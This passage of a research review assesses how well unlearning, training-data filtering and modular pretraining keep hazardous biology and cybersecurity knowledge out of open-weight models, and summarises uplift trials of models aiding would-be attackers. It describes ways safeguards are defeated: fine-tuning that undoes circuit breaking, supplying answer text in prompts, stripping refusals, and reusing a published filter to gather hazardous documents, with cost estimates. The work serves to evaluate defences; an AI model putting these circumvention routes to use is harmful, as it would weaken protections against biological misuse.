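| Biology | Earlier technique plus weak directions | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |
| Cybersecurity | Representation misdirection | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Cybersecurity | Earlier technique | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
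| Cybersecurity | Earlier technique plus weak directions | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

In biology, retraining recovered 62 percent of the lost accuracy after representation misdirection but only 9 percent after the best combination, which barely affected general ability. The earlier technique accounts for most of the improvement. The result also depends on how many directions the developer excludes. When Xiao and colleagues excluded two instead of eight, the biology score after retraining was 36.7 percent, worse than with the earlier technique alone.

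Sondej and colleagues use the same idea in RepSelect, which weakens the strongest directions in each update. They tested it on three models and five subjects, including biology, cybersecurity and facts about real people. For biology, their simulated attacker trained on 282 examples for ten passes, and they measured the results at the attack's most successful point. After such attacks, the probability that the model gave to correct answers was still lower than in the original model, and the reduction was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best competing method. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked did no better. RepSelect takes only 5 to 20 minutes to run.

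The range of 4 to 40 can mislead, because a multiple can be large when the baseline is small. A reduction of 20 percentage points is 40 times a reduction of half a point. To keep the comparison fair, Sondej and colleagues stopped every method once it had disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text by a small fixed amount. In the biology test on Llama, the older methods had achieved little unlearning by then, so there was little for an attacker to reverse. The multiples mean that RepSelect achieves more within a strict limit on side effects, not that an attack takes 40 times as long.

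In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that, for unlearning to last, the change should fall on weights that matter more for the unwanted subject than for everything else. They say moving the weights further is not enough, because random damage also moves them a long way. Their method sets the selected weights to zero. It reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on cybersecurity from 58.3 to 42.9 percent, and retraining on harmless text restored none of the lost accuracy.

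That result is impressive against a weak attack, but the model kept more than half of its lead over guessing. Its general ability also fell from 78.8 to 66.8 percent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation for the resistance is weaker when the attacker has text on the forgotten subject. They tested that case, but with made-up facts that the models had learned through fine-tuning. Unlearning looked unusually durable for this kind of knowledge in Deeb and Roger's experiments.

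*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests an even smaller retraining attack. A standard unlearning method had reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP biology to 26 percent, and retraining on just 60 examples raised it to 63 percent. With the paper's additional training, the score after the same attack was 36 percent. Sixty examples are a useful minimum, but a serious attacker would collect more. Researchers have tested filtered models against far longer attacks, so there is not yet evidence that the new unlearning methods are comparably resistant.

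### How much of the recovery is genuine

Nearly all these figures come from multiple-choice tests, and a model can choose the right option without being able to explain it. A study that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2026 examined six unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning on school mathematics problems raised the biology score of the version unlearned with representation misdirection from 28 to 70 percent, close to the original 73. Its general ability fell slightly, so the gain didn't come from a broad improvement. In a version unlearned with a form of gradient ascent, the biology score rose from 26 to 54 percent, but general ability also rose from 25 to 55. This unlearning method had damaged the whole model, and the fine-tuning may mostly have repaired that damage.

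The researcher also recovered answers by altering the models' internal values, then read what two of the models wrote when their choice changed to the correct one. The reasoning supported the choice in only 40 percent of these answers from one model and 47 percent from the other. In the rest, it contradicted the choice, made no sense or did not support it.

The baseline for these percentages is how often the same models' reasoning supported their answers on questions they had answered correctly all along, which was only 63 and 60 percent of the time. The reasoning was therefore about two-thirds to four-fifths as likely to support a recovered answer as one the models had never lost. Guessing explains part of the difference. The first model's score rose to 54 percent, and if it knew some answers and guessed the rest, nearly three in ten of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The samples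 were small, and the check on fine-tuned models showed a similar pattern but used an even smaller sample.

The study gives a good reason to discount benchmark recovery somewhat, but not to dismiss it. A person planning an attack needs consistent explanations, and the unlearned models contradicted themselves far more often than the original did, even on questions they got right. More training might fix this, but the step counts don't include that training, and these experiments don't measure how much it would take. Until someone does, we shouldn't assume that an attacker who has restored a model's test score has the full chance of success, p1, that the complete model would provide.

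## How much effort it takes to replace knowledge withheld from training

When a developer filters a subject out of the training data, an attacker has to teach it to the model instead of uncovering what is already there. In the published experiments, this takes more work than undoing ordinary unlearning, but the processor time still costs less than $200. The text containing the missing knowledge often costs more than the processor time, and its price varies widely by subject.

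### Why missing knowledge costs more than hidden knowledge

Suppose a model has learned 10,000 unrelated facts about viruses, and a developer suppresses them all with one broad change to the weights. An attacker who reverses that change by retraining the model gets every fact back, including those missing from the retraining text. Deeb and Roger's experiments with held-out facts showed this kind of recovery. If the developer had instead filtered the facts out of the training data, learning some of them would not help the model learn the rest, and the attacker would need text containing all 10,000.

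The amount of training also grows with the number of facts. If an attacker had to restore 10,000 facts, and the model had to read a 100-token passage about each one 20 times, the training would take at least 20 million tokens. One modern processor could train a 7-billion-parameter model on that many tokens in under an hour. Collecting a million tokens of text that covers every fact could take far longer.

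Real knowledge has more pattern than this, so an attacker can often manage with less text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers had excluded many viruses, on viral sequences but left out one species. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA of a kind it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, a common AI data-centre processor, or about $3 at $4 an hour. Related species have similar sequences, so a few representative ones were enough.

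### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

The fullest test on language models is still *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first stage used 500 billion tokens from a general web dataset, and the second used 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialist material. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.42 percent of documents from the first stage and 9.36 percent from the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second it also used the classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless, so it removed only 4.96 percent. Neither filter noticeably lowered the models' scores on general tests.

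A model can beat chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing biology, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. To correct for this, the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version. Recovery figures based on the original questions may therefore include some relearned test-taking skill.

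For the main attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had gathered. Two passes through the papers covered 305 million tokens and took roughly 10,000 steps. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that scrambles a model's internal values when it processes hazardous text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

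A second attack used ordinary Wikipedia articles. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. This is the study's clearest evidence that filtered knowledge is missing from the model rather than hidden in it.

The researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, which they describe as the amount of training that the models resisted. Maiwald and colleagues, summarising the same results, describe it as the amount needed to recover the lost performance. On either reading, the figure is the rough size of an effective attack rather than a point at which the protection suddenly fails. The models were weak for their size because the team trained them only until the unfiltered version reached 50 percent on WMDP's biology questions.

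O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and mixed these versions into the later training data. The false papers slowed the attack slightly at best, and they often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text made the models familiar enough with biological language to pick up clues in the questions.

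### When the attacker supplies the answer

Filtering failed when the answer was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions, again with Claude's help, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When given the abstract along with the question, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it get questions wrong even with the abstract.

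Fine-tuning the model and then giving it the abstract defeated every tested defence. Fine-tuning disables the circuit breaking, and the abstract replaces what the filter withheld. The attacker doesn't have to teach the model any virology, so this attack probably takes far fewer than 10,000 steps, given how quickly fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. The combined defence can therefore probably be defeated with much less effort than it takes to defeat the filter by retraining.

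However, the test shows only that a filtered model can use an abstract that contains the answer. A real attacker must first find the right page and may need to combine information from dozens of pages. The model's ability to use supplied text weakens filtering as a safeguard, but it can be useful when a company hosts the model. The researchers suggest that the company could serve one filtered model to everybody and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only for users it trusts.

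### The processor bill

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives the size of the retraining attack:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The original training took about 2.3 × 10²² operations by the same rule, so the attack needs less than 0.06 percent of that compute. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps a third of that, so the attack would take about ten hours on one H100.

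This agrees with the $50 estimate from Maiwald and colleagues, who assume ten hours on a slightly newer processor at $5 an hour. They based this on a statement in *Deep Ignorance* that the attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, which they read as the total for all four fine-tuning runs. If it meant 17 hours for each run, the price would be $170.

The developer's filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, nearly 300 times as much as the attack. The developer only has to do this once, though, while attackers who don't share their results each have to run the attack themselves.

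O'Brien and colleagues ask in the paper whether this much resistance is enough, and their answer is cautious. They call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" and expect anyone who can run 100 steps to be able to run thousands. (O'Brien has since become more doubtful about relying on filtering alone.)

Training the largest models on the same 305 million tokens would cost more, about $22,000 for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro if every parameter were used for every token. Many very large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the cost. A larger model might also need more or less text than a small one.

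### What the text costs

O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle may be getting the training text. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they infer that a good set of documents for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. At $20,000, the text would cost 400 times as much as the processor time. A dangerous collection might be harder to assemble than WMDP's harmless one, because few people know what belongs in it and most of them are unwilling to help.

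The comparison with WMDP probably exaggerates the cost. The $200,000 covered exam questions, which experts had to write, as well as documents. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used existing scientific papers. An attacker would still have to choose the right papers from millions, but that costs less than writing questions. The researchers did not release the documents their filter removed, but they published the filter's code. Someone could use the same kind of filter in reverse to collect hazardous documents.

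A more general problem with the data argument is that attackers can usually collect the removed documents themselves. A filter can only remove documents that the developer had collected, and most of those come from the public web. Attackers mainly have to find, select and clean the text, which takes real effort but is not a permanent barrier.

In some fields, the data needed to restore withheld knowledge is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, restored viral knowledge using public protein sequences. This slightly reduced accuracy on other proteins, but in a medium-sized model the loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

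They also tested what an attacker could do without any viral data by fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions about viral mutations improved enough to close 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model, but the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed well ahead. In this field, data the filter allows can replace part of what it withheld, whereas Wikipedia articles replaced nothing in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference makes sense because mutations in viral and non-viral proteins follow many of the same physical rules, while encyclopedia articles on unrelated subjects have no such connection with virology.

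AI can also write some of the training text. To make its gpt-oss model better at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI had another model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet, so it didn't have to pay a biologist to write each example. But an attacker who lacks the withheld knowledge needs a second model that has it and will share it, and someone with such a model could often use it directly. AI-written text is most useful to an attacker who wants to add an older model's knowledge to a newer model that reasons better. The failed attempt to teach false biology also suggests that large amounts of AI-written text may not teach a model what the person training it intended.

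The data argument is strongest for practical knowledge that nobody has published. OpenAI asked PhD scientists to write out procedures they had used in the lab that weren't available online, then describe what would happen if a step went wrong. Models fell well short of experts at this troubleshooting, and extra training on the subject didn't bring gpt-oss up to expert level. But filtering adds little protection here, because a model wouldn't have learned much of this knowledge if it was never in the public text.

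The bottleneck therefore matters most between these extremes, for knowledge that is public but scattered through obscure documents that only a specialist would recognise as important. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of effort put into a dangerous dataset on what a model learns from it is poorly understood. The published attacks all start with text that has already been found. An experiment could measure the effect by giving people with different backgrounds a budget and a filtered model, and having them find the text themselves.

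### A 7,000-fold slowdown and a 13-fold attack

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They argue that filtering whole documents is too crude. About 77 percent of the documents in their dataset contained some medical tokens, so a filter that keeps documents mostly about other subjects lets many medical passages through. Their document filter also discarded a lot of non-medical text, which made up about half the tokens in the documents it flagged.

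They therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but never learns to predict them. In the other, called removal, the developer also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them. Models trained this way scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They could still write about medicine, but badly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

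For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave the 7,000-fold compute slowdown described earlier, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. That figure measures how much knowledge the model lacks, not how much work an attacker has to do to replace it.

In a separate experiment that measured the attacker's work more directly, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model, using the settings that got it there fastest. For comparison, they also attacked a model that had unlearned medicine through representation misdirection. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attack took 13 times as many tokens against token removal as against unlearning, 3 times as many against loss masking, and 1.5 times as many against document filtering. They summarise the best result as about ten times more robust than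 unlearning.

A factor of 13 is useful, but if undoing the unlearning costs $5, it raises the cost to only $65. The result for document filtering is more surprising, because *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering documents was more than ten times as durable as the safeguards it tested. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures. Their results may differ partly because Rathi and Radford counted the tokens needed for complete recovery. The unlearned model improved steeply in its first few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. Counting only the tokens needed to recover half the lost performance, which may be enough for an attacker, would probably have made filtering look better.

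They also found that filtering has to begin early, since waiting until 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add medical knowledge back late in training for trusted users at reasonable cost, while an attacker would still find it expensive. How models learn can't by itself explain this difference in cost, so the developer's advantage must come from already having the hardware and the text that was filtered out. The argument therefore depends again on the price of data.

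### What the companies tested

The two best-documented company studies provide little evidence of how much effort it takes to replace withheld knowledge. In Anthropic's filtering experiment, Chen and colleagues lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions only from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, so the filtered model kept two-thirds of its lead over guessing. An attacker might find the filtered model good enough without restoring anything. The researchers didn't try to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning and left that to later work.

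The study does show how hard it is to judge a filter before training a model on its output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what counted as hazardous, classified test documents best. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers had it check only what a small fine-tuned classifier flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data, and the small classifier worked better as a filter on its own. Chen and colleagues think the test documents, which were written by AI, may have differed too much from real web pages.

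OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed a much wealthier attacker than any of the academic studies did. This attacker was a technically expert group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but it couldn't build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers trained the model using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and biology datasets that a novice would probably have trouble assembling. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the trained model did slightly better than o3 on one task and worse on the others. In tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the high-risk level in biology or hacking.

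This is good evidence of how dangerous experts could have made gpt-oss at the time, but the budget doesn't measure the effort needed to replace the filtered knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and its researchers never trained the model on the removed documents. They acknowledge that doing so might have made it more capable. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing.

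OpenAI had also cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets to about half their normal size. To see whether this mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets. The two did about equally well in biology. OpenAI takes this as a hint that attackers might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. The result also suggests that halving the datasets removed too little to matter, perhaps because the remaining half covered most of the same facts.

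### Larger models and imperfect filters

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the evidence to more model sizes by training language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, all far smaller than the best open-weight models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on everything else. Others found the same pattern for medicine and for viral proteins, so it holds for quite different kinds of data.

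It is less certain whether recovery also gets harder as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein models. The experiments' designs may explain some of this conflict. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, but Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of a larger model's pretraining. In the protein models, the dollar cost of recovery rose with size, from less than $2 for a model with 150 million parameters to about $15 for one with 650 million and up to $79 for one with 3 billion.

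Roland and colleagues also tested an alternative to filtering. Their method adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, and directs much of what the model learns about that subject into its module. A developer can train one model, publish its weights without the virology module, and keep the module for vetted users. After deletion, the model resisted fine-tuning about as well as a filtered model and much better than one that had undergone unlearning.

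That attack used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers say it represents a limited attacker, and they expect more text to restore some of the removed knowledge. Their method may also have a weakness that filtering lacks. In the main experiments, half of the batches of text on sensitive subjects also updated the shared part of the model, which remains when the developer deletes a module. A longer attack might therefore recover more hidden knowledge than it would from a model never trained on that text.

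Modules tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites a filter that catches 98 percent of hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of what it removes is hazardous. If a dataset contained 10 million hazardous documents, the filter would miss 200,000, about eight times as many as the attackers used in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that has learned to process labelled virology in one module tends to process unlabelled virology there too, so deleting the module removes some of what the labels missed. When Roland and colleagues labelled only part of the sensitive text, their method removed far more of the knowledge than filtering did.

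Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but only up to a point. Beyond that, a very capable model might learn the subject from the few examples the filter missed, or from a few that a user supplies. They saw no sign of this at 1.8 billion parameters, and they want researchers to test well above 7 billion. Until someone does, the finding that recovery takes more effort as small models grow is weak evidence about the models attackers would most want to use.

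## What uplift studies say about the value of withheld knowledge

Uplift trials measure all the help a complete model gives, but removing knowledge can prevent only the help that comes from the model's memory. The trials therefore give an upper bound on the gap between p1 and p0 in the formula for expected successes.

The one exception to this ceiling is that a filtered model's wrong answers could leave its user worse off than someone with only the internet. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but unfiltered models have misled many trial participants.

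### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with a chosen background and divide them into groups, preferably at random. Every group gets the same task, time limit and internet access, and one also gets a model, often without its usual safeguards. In the better trials, graders score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a difference too large to be luck is probably due to the model.

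Researchers often report this difference as a ratio, but the number of attacks that removal could prevent depends on the increase in percentage points. A model that raises attackers' success rate from 1 percent to 2 percent doubles it, as does one that raises it from 20 percent to 40 percent. Among 1,000 attackers, the first model adds 10 successes and the second adds 200.

Early trials asked people only to write plans. In 2024 the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without the chatbots of the time. The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students and found small gains that could have been due to chance. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so both results are now mainly of historical interest.

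### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025. The trial recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. For help, 76 could use only the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

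The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that cannot reproduce on its own. Participants received goals without instructions and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The researchers blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

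Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, also published the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
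| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants, although the one for growing cells came close. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models did better on 21. In an analysis they had not planned, they combined the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.6 times.

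The trial was too small to be conclusive. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 to 12 percent. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

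These numbers give a rough upper limit on how many successes removal could prevent. For the three core tasks together, the combined analysis estimated that models made success 1.32 times as likely, with an upper limit of 2.35. If 1,000 novices worked under the trial's conditions, about 66 would succeed with the internet alone. With models, about 87 would succeed, or 155 at the upper limit. Removal would therefore prevent at most about 21 successes, or 89 at the upper limit, even if it were perfect, nobody could undo it, and all of the models' help came from the removed knowledge.

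The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so novices attempting one would probably do worse. But an attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks and would have better models.

Those better models matter because bad advice caused some of the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with requesting the right ones, but many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Only 29 people used fragments and a method that could have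 worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent obtained by counting all 56.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That would raise the maximum benefit of removing knowledge, but perhaps not by much in practice. Choosing DNA fragments takes general skill in molecular biology and reading sequences, and a developer who removed only virology would probably leave most of that skill in the model.

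An experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found a larger difference but had only ten participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model completed the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the success rates hard to interpret.

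The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that worked with sound and video kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model didn't have this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

### Novices at a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the coding and design tasks. Most of the 47 did a single task, either with or without models.

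In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. The effect is large and appeared in seven of the eight sets of problems.

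On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 28 percent with models and 5 percent without them. Expert virologists who could use the internet scored 22 percent. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on a test about human pathogens, 41 percent to 31 percent, but lower in molecular biology, 25 percent to 33 percent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so these novices weren't getting all the help available.

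The written results depend heavily on ten people, although each answered many questions. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The larger problem is that answering questions correctly doesn't show that someone can produce a virus. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people who used models of the same generation were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than people without them.

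Zhang and colleagues also used AI systems to analyse what participants wrote about safeguards. The models were ordinary versions that could refuse dangerous questions, but 89.6 percent of the participants who used them gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. That figure would include people who never triggered a refusal, so it doesn't measure how many defeated a safeguard. The questions were also scientific problems rather than open requests for a weapon. Still, the finding shows that safeguards rarely got in the way of people seeking dual-use knowledge, the kind that removal targets.

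The researchers add that a believable wrong answer, which a filtered model might give, may hinder an attacker more than a refusal. Participants were too trusting. Those with models were right only about 45 percent of the time when they were completely confident. But legitimate users would get the same wrong answers, and a developer can't rely on a model's errors to ruin an attack.

### Trials with trained scientists

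Most of the recent evidence about trained scientists comes from Anthropic's system cards, its published reports on tests of new models. In a 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one group had basic internet resources and another also had Claude without safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people and up to two days, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute found no such trial from the other six companies it examined. In the model's *System card*, Anthropic concluded from this and other tests that it could not rule out a dangerous level of uplift, and it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

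Anthropic later set a harder task, giving biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that the 12 people who used that model averaged 4.3 critical failures, while the 10 who used Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial from 2025, 10 people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6.

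The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a group with only the internet, but the internet-only group had just six people. No one produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Anyone with a working protocol would still have had to do the laboratory work, which is difficult even for experts. Without human help, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures over five attempts, which suggests the biologists added little to what the model could already do.

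Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5, a later 2026 model, includes the strongest sign that a model can replace specialist knowledge. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs produced better plans than all three specialist pairs. The pairs took 16 hours to produce plans that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

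The exercise had only six teams. All of them used the model, so graders had to estimate the time it saved. The teams also produced only a written plan. Still, removing knowledge of plant disease from the model might have restored the specialists' advantage, which makes the exercise more encouraging for supporters of removal than the laboratory trial with novices.

In other tests of the same model, seven chemists with doctorates could use the model and three could use only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift, but the comparison group of three was very small. In another test, five teams, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models, planned a biological catastrophe. They reported moderate to high uplift for most stages and the least for acquiring and producing the agent. Every plan had critical gaps.

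Newer models probably provide more uplift. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on these tests. Both cards give overall judgements rather than success rates. As of early December 2026, there is no published laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model.

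### How much of the help comes from memory

People who doubt that removal is worthwhile can point to the importance of hands-on skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory work from mentors, not from reading, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and recognising how things should look and feel. If this is the main obstacle, most novices will still fail even with a model containing every fact in virology, and removing those facts will make very little difference. The success rates of 5 and 7 percent in the laboratory trial fit this view.

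But the results for individual tasks fit it less well. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy, but more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Novices had more trouble with assembling DNA, where half of the people who requested materials chose the wrong fragments or method before hands-on skill could affect the result.

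This doesn't clearly favour either side. It weakens the claim that nobody can learn laboratory skills without a mentor, and so makes good advice more valuable. It also shows that people can get some of the most useful advice from free videos, which developers can't remove by filtering a model.

Supporters of removal have a better argument if models mainly help with planning and troubleshooting. A person can look up a fact, but someone whose experiment has failed may not know which of many possible causes to look up. The model has to connect the symptoms with knowledge scattered across many specialist documents, and the user can't paste in those documents without knowing which ones matter. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. The share of answers in which participants corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher with a model, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 67 points.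 Having a model made no significant difference to how often participants explained a concept independently or did their own research.

Zhang and colleagues found no uplift on only one task, a long virology design problem on which people without models scored 58 percent and people with them scored 53 percent. Every participant had been given the paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this left the models with little to add, because participants no longer had to find the right source. If so, much of a model's value is in finding or remembering the right knowledge, and a person who already has the right paper doesn't need that help.

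That would mean removal works better against people who don't know what to look for than against those who do. But the evidence is thin. The researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, and some of the models refused to help. Participants could also use an AI research tool that searched the web, so nobody can tell whether a useful answer came from a model's training or from a page it had just retrieved.

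### Novices and experts

Critics often object that trials with novices test the wrong people. Novices may fail with or without a model, while someone with years of training needs help with only one or two steps. Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps supports this objection, since it implies that a successful attack would probably come from a capable actor. A trial could therefore find no uplift among 153 novices even if the same model was very useful to a trained virologist.

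The evidence on who gains most from access to AI models is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5 also suggested that people with more expertise benefited more from the model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes only that uplift may depend on what users already know.

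Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents increasingly detailed instructions to imitate users with more knowledge of biology. The extra detail improved only some results, which also suggests that expertise doesn't always help. But the study did not involve real experts, who could have noticed why an agent was failing and corrected it.

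Some of this disagreement may come from measuring different things. A model can raise a novice's test score more because a novice has more to learn. An expert may learn less but be much better able to use it, because an expert can recognise bad advice and do the laboratory work. Uplift would then look greatest for novices when measured by test scores and for experts when measured by completed projects.

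Removal may matter most for people between novices and experts. A microbiologist who has never worked with a particular family of viruses already has the laboratory skills and lacks only the specialist knowledge. The generalists in the rice exercise were in this position, and a complete model appeared to supply what they lacked. But a trained scientist is also better than a novice at finding the right papers and giving them to a filtered model. A new trial would probably be most useful if it measured whether removal slows such a person by days or by months.

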